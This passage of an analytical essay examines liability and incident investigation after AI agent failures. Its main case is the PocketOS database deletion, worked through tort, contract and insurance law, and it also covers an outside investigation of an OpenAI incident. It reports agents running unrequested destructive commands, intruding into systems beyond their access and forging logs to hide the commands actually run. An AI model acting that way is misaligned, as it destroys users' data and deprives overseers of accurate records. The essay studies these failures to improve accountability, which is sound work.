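OpenAI held most of this but still couldn't supply everything. The scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on also left out how the behaviour arose in training, so Wijk and colleagues could not trace the breach to a faulty reward. A full rerun of the PocketOS failure would need cooperation from Anthropic, Anysphere, PocketOS and Railway. A European consumer might be able to rely on a legal presumption instead, but an engineer couldn't use it to find out what to repair.

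Some parts are much easier to test than others. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume is on record, so Railway could send the same command to a test volume and see whether its new delay works. That test would take a few minutes and wouldn't need a model. To find out how much Claude contributed, investigators would have to recreate the whole task and run it hundreds of times with at least two models. They will therefore find it easier to prove that a backend contributed than that a model did, so a lack of evidence against the model shouldn't count in its favour.

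The transcript may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they analysed, that agents had made the log show one command while a different one ran. These were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. An investigator can catch some of this by comparing the transcript with a log the agent couldn't reach, such as the backend's. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder. Those records contain nothing about the agents' reasoning, but they don't depend on the agents' account of what they did.

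## Whether the loss falls on the party that could have prevented it

A court or a contract can assign a loss to one firm without working out how much each part of the system contributed to it. Many people think whoever could have prevented a failure should pay for it. Lawyers developed two versions of this idea for ordinary accidents, long before AI agents existed.

### The Hand formula and the cheapest cost avoider

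The older version comes from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi instead sought to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He therefore favoured placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the least expense, even if that party hadn't been careless.

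An example with invented numbers shows how the tests differ. Suppose a small software company would lose $300,000 if an agent wrongly deleted its database, and the chance of this is 1% a year. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, and three firms could reduce it:

| Precaution (all figures invented) | Yearly cost per customer | Expected loss prevented if nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|
| The host delays every deletion by 48 hours | $5 | $2,400 |
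| The customer keeps a current copy with another host | $600 | $2,700 |
| The harness asks a person before any destructive command | $400, mostly staff time | $1,500 |

Under Hand's formula, all three firms would be careless if none of them acted, because each precaution costs less than it saves. Calabresi's test would put the loss on the host, which can prevent most of it for $5.

The precautions also affect each other. Once the host adds the delay, the expected loss falls to $600. A second copy would prevent 90% of that, or $540, so it would no longer be worth its $600 cost unless the customer wanted it for other reasons. Whether the customer was careless therefore depends partly on what the host did and whether the customer could have known about it.

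### Who could have prevented each condition at PocketOS

Nobody has published real costs for the nine conditions behind the PocketOS deletion, so the last column gives only rough judgements.

| Condition | Who could have prevented it | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mismatched credential | PocketOS | Small for this one, but some mismatch is bound to occur |
| 2. Unrequested, unchecked deletion command | Anthropic, through training | Large, with an uncertain result |
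| 3. Token in a readable file | PocketOS | Minutes, if someone remembered the file |
| 4. Token with excessive powers | Railway, by offering narrower ones; PocketOS could only have reduced the damage | Probably weeks for Railway |
| 5. No approval before the command ran | Anysphere, or PocketOS if it had changed a setting | Small to set up, then a steady cost in staff time |
| 6. No delay on API deletions | Railway | Days |
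| 7. Backups lost with the volume | Railway, by separating them | Moderate |
| 8. Three-month-old independent backup | PocketOS | Hours, plus storage |
| 9. Slow recovery | Railway | Moderate, mostly preparation |

Railway looks like the cheapest cost avoider for condition 6. Abdelwahab writes that the company had already built many of the relevant safeguards and that the agent bypassed them through a "legacy endpoint". Prevention therefore mainly required connecting an existing feature to the API, at the risk of disrupting customers' scripts that relied on immediate deletion.

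In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that API deletions had no grace period and that the documentation described them as permanent. The reply can be used against Railway, because it shows the company knew of the hazard, and against PocketOS, because it shows the documentation warned customers.

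PocketOS could also have taken easy precautions. According to Railway's *Use Cases*, Railway maintains and patches its database templates, while customers turn on backups and recovery features themselves. PocketOS had backups on Railway, but it needed a recent copy somewhere the same command couldn't reach. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer called sungkhum raised the incident with Railway, and another customer replied that they had added a ready-made backup template on top of the standard backups. This apparently took them little effort once they had read about PocketOS.

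In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test, asking which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. PocketOS knew what its bookings were worth but apparently didn't know what its token could do. Railway did, but it didn't know whether a volume held a business's only live data or an abandoned experiment. The refined test still points to Railway as the party better placed to delay the deletion, because a host can keep a volume for two days without knowing what it is worth.

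Anthropic is a poor candidate to bear the loss on these facts, since nobody knows how much training would have prevented condition 2. It would seem a better candidate if the question covered deletions by Claude-based agents at every host, because one change to the model could then replace thousands of separate precautions.

### The economic loss rule

American courts seldom make this comparison in tort cases where a business has lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant generally can't recover purely financial losses in negligence or product liability without an injury to a person or damage to other property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied the rule in maritime law to defective turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that buyers can protect themselves by contract against a disappointing product. A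 related rule blocks claims by outsiders, such as a shop that loses trade because someone else's negligence closed the road.

PocketOS would have to argue that its database was "other property", separate from the products that failed. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose, and Railway recovered the data anyway. PocketOS's remaining losses were mostly working time and perhaps customers. The car rental firms would have an even harder time bringing a claim against Railway, because they had no contract with it and lost only business. Some states make exceptions for parties with a special relationship, but a rental firm and the company that hosts its supplier's software hardly know of each other.

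European product liability law mostly excludes business losses as well, so on both sides of the Atlantic the claim usually depends on contract.

### What the contracts provide

The four contracts put nearly all of the loss on the customer. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* is for business customers, and its *Terms of Service* apply to those who sign up without such an agreement. The other two are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor is now Grok Build, with the same harness, but Anysphere remains the contracting party.

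| Contract | Limit on the supplier's total liability | Lost data | Effect of gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, business agreement | Fees for the past 12 months | Excluded | Lifts the limit but not the exclusion |
| Anysphere, standard terms | Fees for the past six months or $100, whichever is greater | At the customer's risk where code runs automatically | No exception |
| Anthropic | Fees for the past 12 months | Excluded | No exception |
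| Railway, enterprise agreement | Fees for the past 12 months | Excluded | Lifts both |

All of these limits apply only as far as the law allows. Under Anysphere's standard terms, a customer that paid $200 a month (another invented figure) could recover at most $1,200, against a loss that might be $300,000. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set an even lower limit for test versions of its services: $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

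Under both Anysphere contracts, a customer who enables automatic execution of code assumes all the risks, including data loss, and is "solely responsible" for safeguards and monitoring. The unanswered question about condition 5 therefore matters. If PocketOS hadn't enabled the feature, this clause wouldn't apply, though the business agreement would still exclude liability for lost data.

Railway makes the enterprise customer responsible for all uses of its service that result from access the customer provides. The customer is also responsible for the acts of "Authorized Users", defined as employees, consultants, contractors and "agents". The drafters presumably meant human agents, but the clause on all uses is broad enough to cover software that holds the customer's token. The customer must also make its own backups, and Railway warns that the service isn't meant to be the "sole repository"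 of anything. If an outage is Railway's fault, the remedy is a credit. Two full days of downtime in a 30-day month would earn a credit equal to that month's fees.

PocketOS may never have signed that agreement. A small customer would normally accept Railway's *Terms of Service*, whose published summary also lists caps on damages and a duty to defend Railway against certain claims by others. Anysphere's current terms may also differ from those that applied in April. The *Provision record* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates the standard terms to 3 September 2026. But the general approach is older. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) records a June 2025 update under which users bore all risks of relying on the AI's suggestions.

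Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway promise to cover outsiders' claims against their customers only when the claims concern intellectual property, so these indemnities don't help with a deletion. Customers make broader promises to the suppliers. An enterprise customer of Railway must cover claims against Railway that result from the customer's own negligence. If a rental firm managed to sue Railway, Railway could argue that storing the token was negligent and try to make a customer in PocketOS's position pay.

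PocketOS reached Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic's customer was probably Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and Anthropic's liability cap wouldn't bind PocketOS. But without a contract with Anthropic, PocketOS would need a tort claim, which the economic loss rule would probably defeat. Anysphere also disclaims warranties on behalf of its "Key Technology Providers", which include suppliers of AI models.

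So the loss from condition 6 falls mainly on customers, although only Railway could have prevented it. Railway changed its API within days of Crane's article, without a judgment against it, so bad publicity can create some of the same pressure to fix a fault as liability. By contrast, Railway referred the customer who lost a volume on 13 April to the documentation.

### How insurers draw the boundary

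A business left with a loss may turn to its insurer. American companies usually hold commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims by others for bodily injury, property damage and some offences such as defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all these harms when they are "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code.

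Claude fits that definition, and Cursor probably does too once it has a model inside it. Railway's API doesn't, because it isn't a trained model. But the exclusion covers losses "arising out of" AI, so the AI doesn't have to do the damage itself. American courts often read that phrase broadly, and the Texas Supreme Court has taken it to mean that the harm wouldn't have happened without the thing named. Without the model's output, PocketOS's volume would still have existed on Saturday. On that reading, a deletion arises out of AI even when an ordinary API carries it out at an agent's request.

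A policyholder would answer that courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. Railway could add that its API would have treated a careless engineer's command the same way. That is a fair point about the API's design, but an agent still sent this command, so the insurer would probably have the better argument in a state that reads the exclusion broadly. The resulting boundary is unusually wide, because it puts an ordinary database on the AI side whenever an agent gives the instruction.

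In the PocketOS case the exclusion would hardly matter, because the standard policy already excludes most losses of electronic data and doesn't count data as tangible property. It would matter more if an agent used an ordinary thermostat's interface to warm a cold store and spoiled a customer's food, which would be a familiar property damage claim without the exclusion.

Other policies are more relevant to lost data. Professional liability insurance could cover the rental firms' claims against PocketOS. However, in 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for this and similar cover that applies to almost any use of AI. Cyber insurance can pay for restoring data and for lost income, usually after a waiting period of some hours. But some policies require a security breach, and an insurer could argue that an agent with a valid token didn't breach security. A policy that also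 covers accidental system failures would suit PocketOS better.

A few insurers explicitly cover AI failures. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began offering AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched insurance for agents, linked to audits against its own standard. A policy that pays only when a system does worse than it did in testing may not cover an agent that deletes the wrong database. If the agent always had a small chance of making that mistake, it may still be performing as expected.

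### Liability for the coordinator or for each layer

If contracts and insurance leave the loss with a party that could not have prevented it, the law could assign it differently. One proposal is to make the party that coordinates the agent liable. Burgess uses Promise Theory, in which each independent part of a system can promise only its own behaviour, to argue for something similar. Because the harness accepts the model's suggestions and selects the tools, he assigns "ultimate responsibility" to the agent's owner, including responsibility for cleaning up any mess that affects third parties.

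Blycha and colleagues call it an open question whether the law should go further and impose strict liability on whoever deploys an agent, or on whoever is responsible for the agent that directs a swarm of others. Either rule would have the advantage of giving an injured outsider one obvious party to claim against.

At PocketOS, though, it is unclear who the coordinator was. Anysphere wrote the software that accepted the model's output, but PocketOS set it to work and gave it access to the files. Burgess's principle that whoever receives a request decides whether to act on it also points beyond both companies to Railway, whose API was the last component that could have refused the request. He accepts that a tool's settings are responsible for the access they allow. But he also says that users take on the risk of using tools when they agree to the terms and conditions, which leaves the provider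 answerable only for serious bugs. Who bears the loss would then depend on contracts that the suppliers wrote, and he concedes that people often agree to those "with only half a thought".

The alternative is to make each firm liable for the layer it controls. Cloud companies have long described their duties this way, with the provider securing the cloud itself and the customer securing what it puts there. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that agents need a different model because they spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. The new model would have to establish who can act, who can stop the action, who can prove what happened and who pays.

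Assigning liability by layer works well for several of the nine conditions. Railway would be liable for the missing delay and PocketOS for the old backup. Liability for the token is harder to assign, because Railway decided what the token could do, PocketOS left it in a file and Cursor let the agent read that file. A rental firm with no booking records on Saturday morning can't be expected to work out which company is responsible before making a claim.

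The two proposals could work together. The firm that offers the service to outsiders would pay them first, then recover from each supplier for failures in that supplier's layer. For example, PocketOS would compensate the rental firms and claim from Railway for the missing delay. But that claim would recover little while contracts cap Railway's liability at a year's fees. The law would also have to limit such caps, at least for failures that only the supplier could have prevented.

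### Customers who cannot inspect or renegotiate

Defenders of the present contracts usually argue that the customer chooses what to connect and knows best what its data are worth. A supplier charging $200 a month can't tell which customers would lose $300,000 in a failure. If it had to cover every customer's losses, careful customers would pay higher prices to insure careless ones.

A small company can't do much with that choice when the risk lies in the model or the harness. It can't examine Claude's training, and it may learn how a safeguard works only after the safeguard has failed. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish the boundary of an interface from the boundary of accountability. A company can hand tasks to an outside agent and still have to answer for the results. They argue that when a company's rules move from software that enforces them into instructions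 for an agent, the company keeps responsibility for the decisions but loses the controls that made them manageable. PocketOS's ban on destructive commands was such a rule because it existed only as text.

Renegotiation is mostly for larger customers. Under Anysphere's business agreement, an individually agreed order form overrides the general terms, so a big buyer could ask for a higher cap. Someone who signs up online gets the standard terms, which Anysphere can change by posting a new version.

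The objection doesn't excuse PocketOS for failing to keep a recent copy of its database elsewhere, which it could have done without inspecting any model or persuading anyone to amend a contract. The objection is much stronger for conditions 2 and 6, where no precaution available to the customer would have changed the model's output or delayed the deletion.

English courts can reject an unreasonable limit on liability in standard terms between businesses, and German courts review such terms too. American courts rarely release a business from contract terms it accepted. Texas law governs Anysphere's terms where possible, and customers must bring any lawsuit in Wichita County or Tarrant County, Texas.

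## Whether one report can serve both learning and liability

An enterprise customer who wants to lift Railway's cap on damages has to prove gross negligence, and the best evidence might be Railway's own account of what went wrong. Suppliers therefore have a reason to write little about their failures, but engineers who want to prevent a repeat need an account of every condition they could change. At the invented photo company, a full post-mortem would list the "allow" rule, the administrator's token and the tool without a limit, and a lawyer for the 340 customers could use that list to outline a claim.

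### How the law keeps them apart

Annex 13, ICAO's rules on aircraft accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and leaves blame and liability to other proceedings. It also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to future investigations.

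American law bars litigants in damages suits from using the NTSB's own report, with its analysis and probable cause, but lets them use investigators' factual reports. Investigators can also testify about what they observed, though not about their opinion of the cause. A claimant suing Uber over the Tempe crash could therefore have used the factual findings on when the software detected Elaine Herzberg, but would have needed another expert to say that Uber's safety culture was inadequate. The bar applies only to civil suits for damages, not to criminal prosecutions.

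Pilots and other aviation staff can report problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who report. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement, with exceptions for matters such as accidents and crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). The paper reviews incident reporting in nine American industries and finds that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two aims often call for opposite designs.

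Confidentiality alone isn't enough to get companies to join. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join such a scheme more readily, since they compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details.

Outside aviation, American companies have more limited protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a later repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault. If PocketOS sued Railway in federal court, it couldn't argue that the new 48-hour delay proves the old API was defective. But if Railway claimed that a delay had been impractical, PocketOS could use the new delay to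 show otherwise.

The rule covers repairs, but several federal appeal courts have held that it doesn't cover an investigation or report that came before the repair. A court might therefore exclude evidence of the delay Railway added to its API but admit an internal memo on why the API needed it. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products.

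### Capital One and the reports nobody writes

Companies that investigate a data breach have no equivalent of the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits, so they rely on the confidentiality that American law gives to lawyers' work. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer relies on. Work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts, such as those recorded in server logs. A company that suspects a breach often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators.

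Capital One followed this practice in 2019, after the theft of 100 million customers' personal data. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security firm Mandiant. Mandiant wrote a report with a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. Customers sued and asked for the report. On 26 May 2020, a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and the district court affirmed the order on 25 June, according to the law firm Willkie.

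The court found that the bank hadn't shown the report would have been any different without a lawsuit. It stressed that Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had passed the report to technical and management staff. Both facts counted against keeping the report secret, but they also made it more useful, since Mandiant had worked with the bank before and the staff could act on its findings. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020) records the bank's complaint that companies would have to choose between using the consultant who knows their networks and having legal protection.

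The ruling is defensible, because work-product protection exists to let lawyers prepare a case and the customers had an obvious use for the report. But it also gave lawyers a reason to prevent similar reports from being written in the future.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that many lawyers had drawn that conclusion. Between 2020 and 2022, the three researchers held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They didn't record the interviews because early discussions suggested that people would refuse or withdraw. At least two of the researchers attended each interview, and one took notes. They then sent all the participants a summary of the findings to check.

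None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that more than 75% now produced none. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

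When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. One described the guidelines as "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted no written recommendations, because a client that had carried out only three of nine recommendations would look careless if one of the other six could have prevented the next breach. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report if the client's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented.

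Some lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough. Investigators disagreed because staff leave and nobody can absorb thousands of network addresses by listening. Insurers might have compared breaches across many clients, but they almost never received anything in writing. One broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photographs. A regulator said he also rarely obtained a report, but often didn't need one to establish a violation. If that is typical, the lack of written reports harms learning more than enforcement.

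Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. They recruited many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms, and lawyers who depended on insurers for work were particularly likely to forbid reports. Investigators also have a commercial interest in making written recommendations, because these can lead to more work for them. But the central finding comes from lawyers' admissions about their own practice, which they had little reason to invent.

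Most of those interviewed thought companies still tested their security before a breach despite the fear of lawsuits, even though courts rarely keep such tests secret. Companies that lose credit card data have to let a certified investigator examine the breach and report to the card industry's standards council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that claimants could obtain that report, but it successfully protected a second investigation, directed by its lawyers, from disclosure. Companies can therefore be required to produce a report even when claimants might use it in court, although the franker discussion may take place elsewhere.

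Schwarcz and colleagues propose making investigation material confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. This would remove the incentive to run investigations through a law firm, but the required disclosures would have to be detailed enough to replace what claimants now get from reports like Mandiant's.

### Who set the terms at OpenAI

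The Hugging Face breach led to two long public reports within seven weeks, so the threat of litigation doesn't always keep a company quiet. OpenAI wrote one and allowed METR and Redwood Research to write the other, but OpenAI set many of the limits on the outside investigation.

OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives 7 to 13 July, probably because nearly all the transcripts date from those days. OpenAI told the investigators it had chosen 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package service on that date, but checking this was outside the scope of their investigation. The period excludes the warning signs in May and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July.

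The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. It was a fair question, given how many of the tasks were impossible, but it also drew attention to a test that other people had built. No question was about why OpenAI's staff acted as they did, so the investigation did not cover the advice of 27 June to let the evaluation continue, even though that date was within the period under review.

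The investigators' access improved as they worked. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later received 1,196 from a broader search that overlapped with the first. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

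OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed the published report to include thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, no redaction affected anything important to their conclusions. Their only payment was free computing credit.

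They also write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. But an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften a report even if no court will ever read it.

### What METR proposed

METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before it agreed on the scope with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. The OpenAI investigation met only part of that standard:

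| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to IM1, the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes address the cause | Out of scope |
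| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also wants investigators to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This test would come much closer to establishing a cause than OpenAI's comparison of trends during training. METR accepts that narrower inquiries can come first, because they give the public basic facts sooner.

The 44 incidents METR cites come from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which supplied non-public information. The study appeared in May, so the count doesn't include the Hugging Face breach. In a progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by what it did to avoid detection. These ratings cover the agent's conduct, not whether staff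 ignored an alert or left a credential exposed. The 44 cases are good evidence that agent misbehaviour isn't confined to one company, but they can't show how often it happens or how often management was at fault.

The seven questions at OpenAI support the complaint by Nguyen and colleagues about inquiries that start from the model's behaviour. METR's full plan would partly address that complaint, because tracing a disposition to particular training runs would lead investigators to the people who designed those runs. It still wouldn't lead them to the executives who reportedly put release dates ahead of monitoring. For that, investigators would also need to ask who received each warning and who had the authority to stop the work.

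### Compulsory publication of traces

Hugging Face has called for compulsory publication of agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents did. Outsiders would then no longer depend on the transcripts a company chooses to release. They would also get material that incident databases lack, such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history.

Ezell and colleagues call that material potentially sensitive. Traces from the July breach would contain working credentials, attack methods and other people's data, so a company would have to redact them heavily. Few readers could understand what remained, since even the METR and Redwood investigators needed AI agents to read most of their transcripts.

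Traces alone would also give a lopsided account, because they record the agents in great detail and the staff hardly at all. Someone who had only the traces could explain how agents found the message board, but not why OpenAI restarted the evaluation on 7 July. A better rule would require companies to preserve traces, alerts, staff messages and records of decisions, and to give them to an investigator with the power to demand them. The investigator could then publish whatever was safe to publish. The law would have to specify what companies must record, or some would create fewer records, as breach lawyers have.

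### Whether to protect an AI investigation body

A public body modelled on the NTSB could investigate without an invitation and set its own scope, which would solve most of the problems at OpenAI. This requires giving the body legal powers rather than protecting the company. Protection matters for information that investigators can't get by demanding documents. OpenAI's records may show what the on-call staff wrote on 27 June, but only the staff can explain what they thought the alert meant. With California suing and the Federal Trade Commission planning to compel testimony, a careful lawyer would presumably tell them to say as little as possible.

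Some evidence suggests that protecting reports from legal discovery would help. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents with such protection, though the survey did not measure whether they actually did. They also cite Kesari's finding that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement deterred careless practices. Reporting to an authority that can punish the reporter may therefore also prevent harm, even if the reports are less frank.

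The main objection is that protection would help companies at the expense of victims and prosecutors. This objection is stronger for AI than for aviation. After a plane crash, a claimant's expert can often work from wreckage and recorded flight data. After an agent failure, the defendant may own nearly all the evidence, some of it may disappear within weeks, and reading it can cost more than the claim is worth. A small business that couldn't use the official analysis would often be unable to produce its own.

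Employees also need protection from their employers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other staff may now hesitate to speak up. A law that kept their statements out of court but let their managers read them would do little to reduce that hesitation.

These objections justify narrow protection rather than none. The law could keep the body's analysis and its confidential interviews out of damages suits, as aviation law largely does, while leaving logs, e-mails, alerts and training records open to claimants, regulators and prosecutors. A company shouldn't be able to make an existing e-mail secret by handing it to the investigators. The body would also publish a separate factual report that anyone could use in court, which would most help claimants who can't afford their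 own investigation. Some of them would still lose cases they might have won with the official analysis, and lawmakers would have to decide whether safer systems justify those losses.

Better evidence could make the choice easier. Forensic firms could test the lawyers' recollections by counting how many of their investigations ended in a written report before and after the Capital One ruling. If California's suit uncovers important management decisions that OpenAI left out of its August report, that would suggest that legal risk shaped the report, although embarrassment or trade secrets could also explain the omissions.

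The most useful test would be a trial of protected investigations for some types of incident. Researchers could compare these investigations with ordinary post-mortems to see whether they identified more conditions within the company's control, whether the company fixed those conditions, and whether similar failures became rarer. Researchers would also have to track whether injured parties recovered less money or waited longer for it. If protected reports were no franker than ordinary ones, there would be no reason to ask victims to give anything up.
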